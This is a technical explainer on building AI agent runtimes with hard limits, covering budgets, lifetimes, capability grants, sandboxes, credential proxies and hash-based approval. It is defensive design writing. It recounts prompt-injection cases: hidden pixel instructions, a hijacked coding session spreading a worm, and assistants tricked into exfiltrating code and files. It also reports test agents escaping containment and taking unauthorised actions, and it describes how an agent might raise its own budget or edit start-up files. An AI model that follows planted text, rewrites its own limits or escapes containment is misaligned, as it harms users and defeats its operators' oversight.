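# Agent runtimes with hard limits: lifetimes, budgets, tool lists and settings the agent cannot change

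## What a runtime with hard limits is, and what it protects against

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a job by using software tools. It might query a database, read the answer, edit a file and send a message. The model produces only text, and a program around it turns that text into actions and returns the results. Engineers call this program the runtime, or the harness. A runtime with hard limits starts an agent with no powers, gives it a short list of tools for one job, counts each call against a budget and shuts the agent down at a fixed time. The rules and counters behind those limits are stored where the agent cannot change them.

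An accounting agent without such limits ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges when it fell into a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (paid requests to another program) in less than an hour. The loop, which involved no attacker, also disrupted live business transactions. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) relays the case from a September report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy.

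The trigger for the loop is less certain. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, writes that the agent was reconciling a financial-services company's books when it met a corrupted null value, a database field with nothing usable in it. A formatting tool failed on the record, and the agent, which could read and write the company's billing databases, kept trying to force a correction. Churchill, who runs a small company that operates its own agents, attributes these details to Mandiant. Help Net Security reports the loop, the calls and the bill, but not the trigger.

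The totals come to more than four calls a second, at roughly $3.30 each. If a spending alert takes ten minutes to reach somebody's phone, the calls will have cost over $8,000 by then. Churchill's main complaint about billing dashboards, a fair one, is that they report on calls that have already happened. A limit is hard only if something checks it before each call and can refuse the call.

### How an agent runs

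The runtime sends the model text that contains its instructions, the job, a description of each available tool and a record of everything so far. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. If the reply is a tool call, the runtime reads it, runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends the updated text back to the model. This loop may repeat hundreds of times.

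Ordinary code always sits between the model's request and any effect on the world, and that code can block the request. The operator runs the trusted side of the runtime, called the host. The host holds the rules, the counters and the credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems), and it decides whether to act on the agent's requests.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and model providers usually charge by the token. The text the model reads for one request is its context. The runtime normally resends the record on every turn, so later turns in a long job cost more than earlier ones. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth request contains 100,000 tokens, and the model has read about five million over the hundred turns.

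OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of common software security risks, gives dollar figures for this growth. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* quotes them as about $0.001 for a turn at the start of a session and about $0.50 by turn 100. If the cost rose steadily between those points, the session would cost around $25. OWASP's point is that no single request looks alarming, so a limit on each request does not cap the total.

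An agent may also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of its job, and these can unintentionally undo a limit. An agent with a $100 budget that can start ten sub-agents with $100 each has $1,100 to spend in total, and more if the sub-agents can start their own. The remedy is attenuation, which means that an agent can pass on no more than it has itself. For money, this means that the sub-agents' spending comes out of the parent's $100.

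A model receives its instructions and the material it works on in the same context, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this. Someone plants text in a web page, an email or a file, the agent reads it, and the model treats it as an instruction. The text need not be visible to a person. The March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes tests in which the testers hid instructions in a single-pixel image, and the model read and followed them.

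The damage such an instruction can do depends on what the agent can reach. Most agents have ambient authority, a bad arrangement carried over from ordinary computing in which a program gets its permissions from the account it runs under, whatever its task. An assistant that runs under a software developer's account can typically open the files the developer can, even when its job is to rename one variable.

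Mandiant's September edition of *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes an intrusion at a software company in which an attacker hijacked a live AI coding session on a developer's workstation. The assistant recommended a software package that the attacker had poisoned. The attacker then used the developer's session to harvest access tokens for GitHub, the code-hosting service, and to spread a worm across about 100 internal code repositories. The developer's task presumably did not require write access to that many repositories.

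The alternative is to give an agent each permission separately. A capability is an unforgeable token that names one resource and the operations its holder may perform on it, such as reading a particular table. An agent that holds only capabilities cannot use a resource merely because the account has access to it. The grant is the host's record of what one agent may do in one job.

### The four properties

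The first property is that the agent has only the powers the host grants it. This limits its reach, meaning the systems a failure can affect. According to Churchill, the agent in the accounting case needed only to read the books and, at most, propose corrections for somebody else to apply. With only those permissions, the loop would still have wasted money, but it could not have written to the live billing data.

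A tool list alone cannot enforce hard limits if one of the tools runs code, because the code can open files and network connections without using the other tools on the list. The runtime therefore also needs a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses the code can reach. Access from the sandbox to the outside is usually through a gateway, a service that all model or tool calls must pass through and that can refuse them.

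Metering every use bounds the total cost. The host keeps a ledger of what it has reserved and what the agent has spent. Before a call, it makes a reservation, an amount large enough for the most that the call can cost. If *S* is the sum already spent, *R* the sum of open reservations, *c* the highest possible cost of the new call and *B* the budget, the host allows the call only when

*S + R + c ≤ B*.

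Afterwards, the host replaces the reservation with the measured cost, a step called settlement. At the accounting agent's average price per call, a $100 budget would have stopped it after about 30 calls, roughly seven seconds into the loop.

Counting calls is a poorer substitute, because one call can use a very large number of tokens. In a blog post that SC Media quotes, Jyotika Singh, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, describes an innocent-looking sentence, added before an ordinary question, that tells the model to question its own reasoning from every possible angle. The model then uses far more tokens than the question needed, but a call counter records only one call.

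A lifetime cap is a time or count after which the host ends the agent, whatever the state of its work. It limits the harm an agent can do while spending too little to reach its budget. An agent that checks a mailbox once an hour might take months to exhaust its budget, and for all that time it has working access and may carry an attacker's planted instruction in its context. A time limit would have been a weak control in the accounting case, where the agent could have spent over $8,000 in ten minutes.

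Finally, the agent must have no write access to the limits, because otherwise it could change them when it reaches them. For example, if the budget is stored in a settings file in the agent's working folder, an agent whose call fails with a "budget exceeded" error may well open the file and raise the number, as it would fix any other setting that blocked its work. Any route by which an agent's output can change the agent's own rules, tools, budget, lifetime or code is a self-modification path. Some of these paths are indirect, such as a start-up script that the agent edits and the host runs the next time it starts.

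A useful way to look for such paths is by trust domain, meaning a set of files, processes and services that the same parties may write to. If the agent can write anywhere in the trust domain that contains the ledger, the ledger cannot enforce a hard limit. The checks must also fail closed, meaning that the host refuses a call when it cannot reach the ledger. A broken ledger then stops every legitimate job as well, but if the host allowed the calls, the agent would have no budget limit for as long as the fault lasted.

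### Mistakes, hijacks and forbidden means

An agent can do harm by mistake. In the example of the accounting agent, a record was bad and a tool failed, but nobody acted in bad faith.

An agent can also do harm because somebody has hijacked it with text. Help Net Security reports a test in which Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's internal assistant, which managed code repositories, that it was taking part in an authorised security test. They gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled, and it copied sensitive internal code and pushed it there.

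A model can also pursue its task by means that its operator has forbidden or never authorised, with no outsider steering it. This is the hardest cause to document, because it is easy to confuse with a mistake. *Incident Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a serious case. On 28 July 2026, during a routine test of hacking ability, the institute's security team detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Agents under test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute had given them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters, so the incident is a poor guide to how often a product in normal use would behave this way. But it is good evidence that the behaviour is possible, and that even an operator with security staff may have to discover it from network traffic.

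Most defences work against one of these causes. A filter for planted instructions would have found nothing in the accounting case. More careful training may make a model less likely to loop without making it harder to deceive. A host that enforces limits checks only the request. It compares the tool, the resource and the price with the grant and the ledger, so its decision is the same whether a corrupted field, an attacker or the model's own plan produced the call.

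In a Forcepoint simulation, a research agent read a poisoned source that kept returning more "related topics" to investigate. This was a hijack, but the resulting bill looks much like the one from the accounting agent's loop. SC Media reports that the agent without limits made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10, while the agent with limits made one, for $0.02. These numbers are weak evidence because Forcepoint chose both the 500-call ceiling and the price per call, used a mock tool in place of a live website, and had not seen this attack in the real world. The protected agent also combined a call budget with a cap on how deep the research could branch and a circuit breaker that ends the run when tasks multiply too fast, so we can't tell what the budget would have done alone.

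Only a limit with no gaps works regardless of why an agent misbehaves. A mistaken agent finds a gap only by accident, but an attacker will look for one, and so may a capable model that treats the limit as an obstacle to its task. If a budget has stopped every honest error for months, that is therefore only weak evidence that it would stop a deliberate attempt to get past it.

### Harm inside the grant

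Hard limits don't stop a bad action that the agent has permission to take. In Mandiant's test, the stolen code went to GitHub, an approved domain, so the transfer didn't break the network rule.

If the grant had named only the company's own repositories instead of all of GitHub, the host could have refused the push. But even a narrow grant leaves room for harm, because an agent can misuse the access its job requires. An agent whose job is to email customers can send a customer the wrong email, and one that may pay invoices of up to $500 can pay $500 to a fraudster. In another of its tests, Mandiant planted a lasting prompt in a user's profile, and the agent then emailed private data to the testers every time that user logged in. A few emails would use little of a budget, and if the job requires sending email to outside addresses, the tool list has to allow it.

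Hard limits cap the damage an agent can do. When writing a grant, it is sensible to assume that the agent will do the worst thing the grant allows, spend the whole budget on it and continue until time runs out. If that outcome is tolerable, the model's behavior matters much less. If it isn't, the grant is too wide or the action needs a person's approval. The operator also has to count all agents together, because a thousand agents with $100 each put $100,000 at risk even if each stays within its limit.

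### Where the design comes from

The idea is older than language models. In the 1990s General Magic built Telescript, a language for programs that travelled between computers to run errands for their owners. Each program carried a permit. According to General Magic's James White, a permit could withhold particular instructions, such as the one that let a program copy itself, and could cap the program's age in seconds, its size in bytes and its total use of resources. The program could read its permit but could not enlarge it. KeyKOS, an operating system of the 1980s, used meters that limited only processor time. Norm Hardy, its chief architect, explained in *KeyKOS Architecture* (1985) that a process could run only while it held a key to a meter with time left in it. The core of the operating system counted the time down, and each meter drew on another above it, so a process could not gain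 time by splitting itself up. A separate mechanism, the space bank, controlled storage.

Research groups returned to the problem in 2026 with systems for running language-model agents. Agent libOS, from Tsinghua University, appeared in June, followed by Amazon's L3M in September and Bounded Autonomy, from Nanjing and Southeast universities, in November.

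## Keeping rules, ledgers and credentials out of the agent's reach

Many agents start out in the same trust domain as their own limits. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for code repositories, puts everything in a job into one trust domain by default. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the keys for such a job are stored in environment variables and configuration files visible to every process on the virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). An agent that can run commands there can read the keys and interfere with the programs that supply its tools. GitHub split up this single trust domain for Agentic Workflows, its product for running agents in these jobs.

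To draw the boundary, an operator first lists everything that determines what the agent can do, then records which parties can change each item, by any route, and what mechanism stops everyone else. An instruction in the prompt doesn't count as a mechanism. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) likewise doesn't treat natural-language instructions as a reliable security boundary. It treats the host and its enforcement code as trusted, but not tool descriptions, outside content or the model's own plans.

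### The inventory

The table covers the items that matter in most runtimes. A tool server is a separate program that supplies tools to the agent, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A hook is a command that the runtime runs at a set moment, such as the start of a session.

| Item | What an agent could gain by changing it | Who may write it | What enforces this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant and policy files | More tools or wider access | A person, or the host when a parent starts a sub-agent | A separate account, outside every folder the sandbox can write |
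| Ledger | More money | The host | A service for which the agent has no credentials |
| Tool definitions and tool-server settings | A dangerous command behind a harmless name | A person | Read-only mount, or approval by hash |
| System prompt | An instruction that survives a restart | A person | A host-side copy, loaded afresh for each job |
| Start-up files and hooks | Code that runs before the checks or outside the sandbox | A person | A block on writes wherever the files lie, plus approval by hash |
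| Runtime code and its dependencies | Freedom from all checks | The operator's release process | A separate account or machine, with versions pinned by hash |
| Credentials | Access that bypasses the runtime | The operator | A key store and proxy outside the sandbox |
| Logs | A way to hide what it did | The host, by appending only | A log service outside the sandbox |
| Timers | A longer life | The host | A process that the agent cannot stop or signal |
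| Saved images | Changes that outlast the sandbox | The operator's build process | Images built from a known recipe, never from a used sandbox |

An agent can usually read its grant or remaining budget without harm, and doing so may help it plan, but credentials need protection from reading as well as writing.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's research runtime of the same name. L3M keeps its state in Git, a version-control system, as separate branches with different writers. Only the runtime appends to the agent's log and to the ledger, which records which agents exist and what grants they hold. A person or a parent agent sets the grant and budget, and the agent writes its own work. L3M is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and one of its theorems is that no agent can issue itself a grant.

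That protection depends on withholding the permission L3M calls "wild", which gives the agent a shell (a tool for running commands) outside the sandbox. With that shell, the agent can reach the grant file and the ledger in one command, and only a review of the call can stop it. In any runtime, one unrestricted shell on the host's side can undo every protection in the table.

The system prompt is the most debatable entry. L3M lets an agent edit its own copy of the text that opens its prompt, although only a person can publish changes to the version that other agents share. Eisenach and colleagues can allow this because text cannot widen a grant. If an agent reads in a file that it may push code to the main branch, it may try, but the runtime will block the push. However, an instruction planted in the prompt would return every time the agent starts. An agent that exists for one job has little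 reason to edit its own prompt, so the table leaves editing to a person.

### Enforcing each entry

The surest way to protect rules, ledgers and credentials is to keep them out of the agent's environment. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a common setup that runs the harness in the same container (an isolated group of processes that shares the machine's operating-system core) as the files the agent works on. This puts the agent's code in the same container as the credentials. Anthropic's Managed Agents service instead runs the harness separately from the sandbox.

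Checks inside the runtime program cannot replace this separation, because they don't cover the programs that a tool call launches. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (AI Red Team, 30 January 2026) therefore calls for operating-system controls, which cover every process however it started.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, also from 2026, compares three arrangements. The chat product, claude.ai, runs code in a disposable container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's files. Claude Code works on a developer's own machine and at first asked permission for every write, command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic then added a sandbox that allows writes only in the project folder and denies network access by default, which cut permission requests by 84%.

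The third product, Claude Cowork, is for office workers, whom Anthropic does not expect to judge shell commands. It runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folder the user selects and the product's own settings folder. Anyone who copies this design should make the settings folder read-only. A hard limit needs to be enforced from outside the virtual machine's operating system, so that it still holds if the agent gains full administrator rights inside it. Two of the six isolation mechanisms work this way.

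Claude Code also has a process outside the sandbox that decides whether each command runs inside it. Anthropic concedes that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can get that process to run a command unsandboxed. The first version of Cowork had no component that could make such exceptions. Anthropic later moved Cowork's main agent loop out of its virtual machine, because the whole product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. It considers the loss of security small because the code the agent runs stays inside. The inventory of settings should include any process that can switch off a sandbox.

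Isolation also makes defenders' work harder, because a company's monitoring software cannot observe activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. To compensate, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but it admits that this isn't live monitoring.

Some files have to be visible to the agent. A read-only mount shows a folder in the sandbox, but the operating system refuses every write to it. Secrets in such a folder can still leak. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists files that commonly hold keys in or near a code folder, including `.env` files, cloud credentials and private keys, and suggests copying in only the source files the job needs. Symbolic links, which are files that point to another path, can lead out of a permitted folder, so the host must follow each link before it checks the path.

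NVIDIA wants a person to edit an agent's configuration files directly, with no dialog for approving the agent's own edits. The 93% approval rate is a good argument for this. NVIDIA also warns against remembering approvals for other risky actions. If a user once lets the agent edit a shell's start-up file for a good reason, a remembered approval would later let an attacker's edit through.

### Approval by content hash

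Sometimes an agent has a legitimate reason to edit a file that will run later. Approval by hash allows this without trusting the agent. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's bytes. With a sound hashing method, nobody can in practice make a file that differs by even one byte and has the same fingerprint.

L3M applies this to Makefiles, which contain commands for building software. An agent may edit a Makefile, but a person has to approve it with a command that no agent can run. L3M then hashes the Makefile, the files it includes by name and the scripts its commands call, and stores the result where no agent session can write. At each run, it compares the current bytes with the approved ones and refuses to run the Makefile if they differ. The model also cannot pass arguments to an approved Makefile, since the wrong argument can make an otherwise harmless script do damage.

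Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does something similar for hooks. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, as of December 2026, the user reviews and trusts an exact hook definition. Codex records the definition's hash and skips any new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it. Datadog Security Labs notes that the review doesn't cover the contents of the files a hook refers to. If a hook runs `session_start.py`, somebody can rewrite that script without changing the hook's hash.

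An approval therefore has to cover everything that will run. L3M's hash covers more than the top-level file, but a Makefile also calls compilers and other programs, which need their own protection as dependencies. The host should also run the same copy it hashed, because otherwise the agent could change the file between the check and the run.

### Writes that take effect later

Blocking direct edits to the grant, ledger and settings still leaves indirect ways for the agent to change them. The agent can write a file it has permission to write, which a trusted program outside the sandbox later reads or runs. That program might be a code editor, a build service or the runtime itself at its next start. Because the program uses its own permissions, the file can cause changes that the agent was never allowed to make, even though the sandbox worked as designed.

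Coding agents have many such paths because their settings are often in the project folder, where the agent is normally allowed to write. NVIDIA points out that hooks and tool servers' start-up commands often run outside the sandbox, because many products sandbox only command-line tools. A bad hook in a shared repository can also affect everyone who copies it.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received several vulnerability reports about Claude Code, three of which concerned code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer copied a repository to review a proposed change, and the repository contained a settings file with a hook. Claude Code read the settings at start-up and ran the attacker's hook before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic now delays reading and running project settings until the user accepts that prompt.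 An outsider wrote that file, but an agent with write access to it could use the same method to affect its own next session.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their containment and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ziv Karliner, who runs Pillar Security, argues in SC Media that an agent's sandbox boundary has to include every system that receives the agent's output, trusts it or acts on it. He sells security for AI systems, but the argument is sound, because a sandbox around the agent alone leaves out the programs that later open its files.

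To close these paths, a program with more authority than the agent must not load or run anything the agent could have written. The two exceptions are when a person or a fixed check has approved those exact bytes, and when the program runs them in a sandbox with no more access than the agent has been granted. To apply the rule, the operator lists every place the agent can write and the programs that later read from each one.

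GitHub's Agentic Workflows come close to this rule. The agent can read the repository but cannot change it. It puts its proposed changes in a buffer, and after it exits, ordinary code filters them by type and number, moderates their content and removes secrets. For example, an operator can allow comments and at most three pull requests (code changes that a person can review and merge) per run. A separate job with the write permission then applies whatever remains. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*, a working draft, describes how this gateway works in version 1.8.0 and later.

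GitHub's *Security Architecture* adds another AI agent that looks for leaked secrets and malicious code in the buffer. This agent may catch things the filters miss, but an attacker may have influenced the text it reads, so the hard limit comes from the filters and the separate write permission.

Proposed code needs a further check, because merging it can change what the next agent does. As of December 2026, GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* lists files that an agent's patch may not change by default, including dependency lists, the agent's own instruction files and the whole `.github` folder, which holds the job definitions. An operator can send such patches to a person instead, or allow them. Pull requests from these agents also don't start automated tests by default, so the agent's code doesn't run just because the agent proposed it.

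A list of forbidden file names will always miss something. GitHub's omits Makefiles and `Cargo.toml`, which lists a Rust project's dependencies. The same product has a stricter setting that refuses every file the operator hasn't named, which is better for an agent with one job.

Files the agent leaves on the machine need the same attention. For agents that need more access, GitHub offers a mode that lets them write to the machine's home and temporary folders. Many programs load their settings from the home folder, so an operator who uses this mode should avoid running anything privileged on that machine afterwards. NVIDIA recommends destroying sandboxes and recreating them from a known good state, after each task or on a schedule. An image saved from a used sandbox would carry the agent's files into the next job.

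### The credential proxy

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested what would happen if somebody tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt arrived in an ordinary-looking email asking for help. It mixed routine set-up steps with an instruction to read the machine's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude followed that instruction in 24 of 25 attempts. Because it came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the connection and keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

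A credential proxy lets the agent use the service without having the credential file in its environment. Anthropic's deployment guide recommends the basic pattern, which works as follows in a runtime with a ledger.

1. The host starts the sandbox with no keys in it and no network route except a connection to the proxy.
2. The agent sends a request without the key, for instance to list the open issues in one repository. It may attach a session token, a temporary password that only the proxy accepts.
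3. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, checks the session, the destination and the operation against the grant. If the call costs money, the host also makes a reservation in the ledger. The proxy refuses the request if any check fails or cannot finish.
4. The proxy adds the real key and sends the request to the service.
5. The proxy logs the request, removes any credentials from the response and passes the rest to the agent.

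Encryption complicates the third and fourth steps. With an ordinary secure web connection, the agent's program encrypts the request before it reaches the proxy. The proxy can see which host the program asks for, but it can't check the operation or add a key.

One solution is a custom tool. The agent asks the tool to fetch a repository, for example, and a program outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request. The other is to let the proxy decrypt the traffic. The operator installs the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that programs there accept the proxy in place of the real service, and the proxy re-encrypts each request before sending it on. This works with any web service, but the operator has more certificates to manage. A custom tool is easier to check when the list of operations is short, because the host defines each one.

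Some programs ignore the setting that directs them to a proxy. If the sandbox has no other network route, their connections simply fail.

The proxy keeps the key from the agent, so the agent can't leak it and nobody can take it from the sandbox to use on another machine or after the job ends. The operator can also cancel one agent's session token without affecting the user's own access, as in Cowork's design.

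The proxy does not prevent harm from actions the agent is permitted to take. It will add the key to a permitted request that deletes the wrong issue, and it will pass data to any destination on its allowlist.

Cowork had a failure of this kind. Its network rules allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's key for those servers. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The network proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was permitted.

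Anthropic now uses a proxy that accepts only requests with the session token issued to that virtual machine, so an attacker's key no longer works. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. This is less secure than running it outside, since code with administrator rights in the machine might be able to tamper with it. Anthropic also concludes more generally that allowing a domain should be treated as granting every function the agent can reach there.

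A proxy may also be unable to distinguish between programs in the same sandbox. GitHub warns against relying on its model proxy to verify the caller when other code already runs in the agent's container. A malicious package the agent installs could use the same connection and spend the agent's budget. In practice, everything in a sandbox shares one grant, so agents with different grants need separate sandboxes.

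Logs are of limited use for detecting a manipulated agent. Anthropic points out that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

Anthropic's custom proxy failed, while the standard isolation software around it held. The company advises builders to be wary of custom components. That advice is difficult to follow in a runtime with hard limits, because the grant check and the ledger are usually custom. The practical answer is to keep that code small and use established software for isolation.

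### Ceilings in a cloud account

The key that the proxy adds has an access policy of its own at the cloud provider. If the agent may edit such policies, it can widen its access there with requests that the proxy permits. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* warns of exactly this. In Amazon's cloud, a program acts under a role, and the role's policies list what it may do. AWS advises operators to put a permission boundary on every agent's role. The boundary is a ceiling that holds even if somebody changes those policies. In simplified form,

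*effective permissions = role's policies ∩ permission boundary*,

so an action needs to be in both.

A boundary limits how much access an agent can gain by rewriting its own policy, but a loose boundary still lets it gain a lot. Suppose the policy lets an agent read one storage folder, and the boundary allows reading and writing in all of the project's folders. If the agent rewrites its policy to allow everything, it can overwrite the project's data, but it still cannot start servers or read another project's files.

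The boundary also fails if the agent can remove it. The operator must not let the agent detach or replace the boundary, or create a role without one. A service control policy, which sets limits for whole accounts across an organisation, is a good place to ban these actions because administrators manage it from outside the agent's account.

AWS also recommends temporary credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes, with a narrower policy for each task. The short expiry limits how long a stolen credential works, but it does little to limit cost, since the accounting agent's loop took less than an hour.

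## Writing the tool list for one job

Suppose a company wants an agent to upgrade one library in one repository and open a pull request for a person to review. The repository, `acme/billing`, is a Python service that uses version 2 of a date-handling library, here called `datelib`. The operator could write this job specification, which the host turns into the grant:

```yaml
job: upgrade-datelib
repository: acme/billing
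tools:
  read_file:         {path: ["**"]}
  search_code:       {path: ["**"]}
  edit_file:         {path: ["src/**", "tests/**"]}
  set_version:       {library: datelib, version: ["3.0.4", "3.1.0"]}
  run_tests:         {suite: [unit, all], network: none}
  push_branch:       {remote: origin, branch: agent/datelib-3, force: false}
  open_pull_request: {from: agent/datelib-3, into: main, max_calls: 1}
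network: []
sub_agents: []
limits: {model_calls: 40, cost_usd: 2.00, minutes: 30}
```

Two asterisks stand for everything in a folder, and square brackets hold the permitted values. The 40 model calls can cost an average of five cents each. The host runs `push_branch` and `open_pull_request` outside the sandbox, so the agent never has a GitHub key.

The arguments need as much care as the tool names. If the agent could choose the remote (the address a push goes to), it could send the company's code to a stranger's repository, as the hijacked assistant in Mandiant's test did. This job allows only one remote and one branch, so the host, not the model, supplies both.

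`set_version` can change one version number to one of two values. GitHub's default rules block any agent patch that changes a dependency list, so an upgrade job needs an exception. This tool is a smaller exception than permission to edit the file. Before the job starts, the operator downloads both versions and the packages they depend on into the sandbox, so the tests can run without a network.

The agent lacks several tools that a developer doing this job would have. It has no package installer, because a planted instruction could make it install a package the attacker chose. It has no web browser, because browsing would expose it to more planted text and give it a way to send data out. The host copies the library's release notes into the working copy instead. The agent can't merge, because the reviewer is the last check on the code. It can't edit the Makefile or anything in `.github`, because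 other programs may later run those files. It also has no access to email, chat, other repositories or sub-agents, because the job doesn't need them.

At worst, the company loses $2.00 and has a bad branch and a misleading pull request. That is tolerable as long as no automated build runs the branch with access to the company's keys.

### Why a tool list is not yet a permission

The tool list that a runtime sends to a model is only text. It affects which calls the model is likely to request, but it doesn't check any of them. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, therefore separates the tools a model can see from the operations an agent may perform. In simplified notation, the runtime admits a request only if

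*live ∧ capability ∧ ceiling ∧ (policy or approval) ∧ budget ∧ typed operation*,

where ∧ means "and". Applied to the upgrade job, the conditions work like this:

| Condition | What the host checks | A request it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Live process | The agent is still running | A push that arrives after the host has ended the job |
| Capability | The agent holds a token for this operation on this resource | A push to another repository |
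| Task ceiling | The operation belongs to this job, however broad the token is | A push to `main` with a token that covers every branch |
| Policy or human approval | A fixed rule allows the request, or a person has approved it | An edit to payment code that company rules reserve for a person's decision |
| Budget | The most the call can use still fits | The 41st model call |
| Typed operation | The request uses a defined operation, and its target is what it appears to be | An edit to `src/../.github/deploy.yml`, which starts in a permitted folder and leads out of it |

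An operator will often reuse one broad capability for many jobs, and the ceiling narrows it to the job at hand. Each condition must be met separately. A person's approval doesn't replace a missing capability, and money left in the budget doesn't authorise a call. The runtime also repeats its checks just before it acts, since the repository may have changed while a person was deciding.

Agent libOS has a separate rule for data. An agent with permission to push still can't push a secret to a destination the host hasn't cleared for that secret.

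Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks through the full Agent libOS runtime and through three simpler arrangements. With a plain wrapper around the tools, 20 of the 29 effects that took place were unauthorised. The count was 20 of 64 with a wrapper that asked for confirmation, and none of 119 with the full runtime. No model took part in these runs, and Zhang built the weaker wrappers by leaving checks out. The result shows what happens without those checks, but it can't be used to rank Agent libOS against other products.

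### Three ways to withhold a tool

The weakest way to keep a model from using a tool is to tell it not to. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a shop's policy that refunds must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card demanded the refund through PayPal, and the model tried to send it there. The model followed the policy in only four of 17 retail tasks designed to provoke violations.

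The host can instead refuse the call, which works whatever the model was told and leaves a record of the attempt. A refusal can also help an honest agent. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) returns the reason for the refusal and suggests trying other tools or arguments. But every refused request uses up one of the job's 40 model calls.

Some designs also penalize agents for refused requests. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its value after every refusal or other anomaly. The runtime revokes all the agent's permissions when the score falls below 0.3, which happens after three anomalies in a row (0.56, 0.39, 0.27). This would stop an attacker probing for gaps, but it could also stop an honest agent looking for the permitted way to do something.

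The third way is never to offer the tool. In its tests, *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) counts an attack as impossible, however cleverly worded, when it needs a tool outside the agent's set of actions. A short list also saves money, since the runtime sends the tool descriptions to the model repeatedly. In 15 paired runs, Zhang compared a full set of descriptions with a short list that the agent could extend as needed. The short list cut input by about a third, but the agent made 6.6 model calls per run instead of 3.7, partly because it had to load tools as it went. The upgrade job's seven tools are fixed from the start, so it should get the saving without the extra calls.

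Hiding a tool from the model doesn't block it if the runtime will still run it on request. A model can write the name of a tool it has never been offered, perhaps because a planted instruction contained it. If the runtime looks that name up in a larger table of installed tools, the tool will run. The host should offer only the tools on the list and refuse calls to any others.

### How one general tool undoes the list

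Giving the agent a shell would make most of the upgrade job's specification pointless, because the agent could then change the Makefile without `edit_file` and install a package without `set_version`.

Limiting the shell to one command protects less than it seems to. Git, for example, accepts options, settings and addresses that can start other programs or send data elsewhere, so a filter that blocks the obvious ones will miss others. Agent libOS therefore offers separate operations for tasks such as comparing files or pushing to an existing remote. The agent can't pass arbitrary arguments to Git, change its settings or add a remote. Zhang warns that this protection fails if the agent is also allowed to run an interpreter, a program that executes code, because the interpreter can run Git directly.

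The upgrade job has the same weakness in `run_tests`, despite the tool's harmless name. It runs code from `src` and `tests`. The agent can write to both folders, so it can put any command in a test, including one that rewrites the Makefile. The path rule on `edit_file` doesn't cover that write.

To close this gap, the operator should have the sandbox mount the rest of the working copy read-only while the tests run. Before a push, the host should also compare the new files with the originals and refuse any change outside the two folders, except to the version number.

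Git's folder, `.git`, needs to stay out of the sandbox. It can contain hooks, which Git runs automatically, and a test could write one there that the host then runs during the push. Agent libOS disables these hooks and stops if the repository's settings call for certain outside programs.

The tool list must also cover the agent's built-in tools. Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its tool servers, which requires no change to the agent's code. Shi and colleagues note that the proxy can't control built-in tools, because calls to them never pass through it.

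### Defaults, merged settings and changing tools

An empty list and a missing list can have opposite meanings. In Agent libOS's current format for task ceilings, an omitted field adds no restriction, while an empty list forbids all outside effects. In the older format, an empty list meant no restriction. If a script tidies the upgrade job's file by deleting empty fields, it removes `network: []`, and a runtime that treats a missing field as "no restriction" then opens the network. A safer runtime rejects any specification with a missing field and reads an empty list as "none".

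Settings often come from more than one place, such as a company policy, a job definition and the call that starts the job. If a later setting can only narrow an earlier one, the job gets only the permissions that both allow, as with AWS's permissions boundaries, and the smaller of the two budgets.

According to *Enterprise Controls*, undated documentation for the agent framework Fabric Harness, a later call can lower a job's budget but can't raise it. The call can also add prohibitions, but it can't replace the job's list of allowed tools. However, the framework combines the job's tools with those from the later call, so the call can introduce a tool that the job's author never considered. The allowlist has to block that tool, which is a reason to write an allowlist even when the job's own set of tools looks complete.

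Progent instead checks a company's general policy first and turns to the rules for the job only if the general policy neither allows nor forbids the call. The job's rules can therefore allow any call that the general policy doesn't cover, but they can't forbid one that it allows. Companies using Progent should write their firm limits as prohibitions in the general policy and keep its permissions few.

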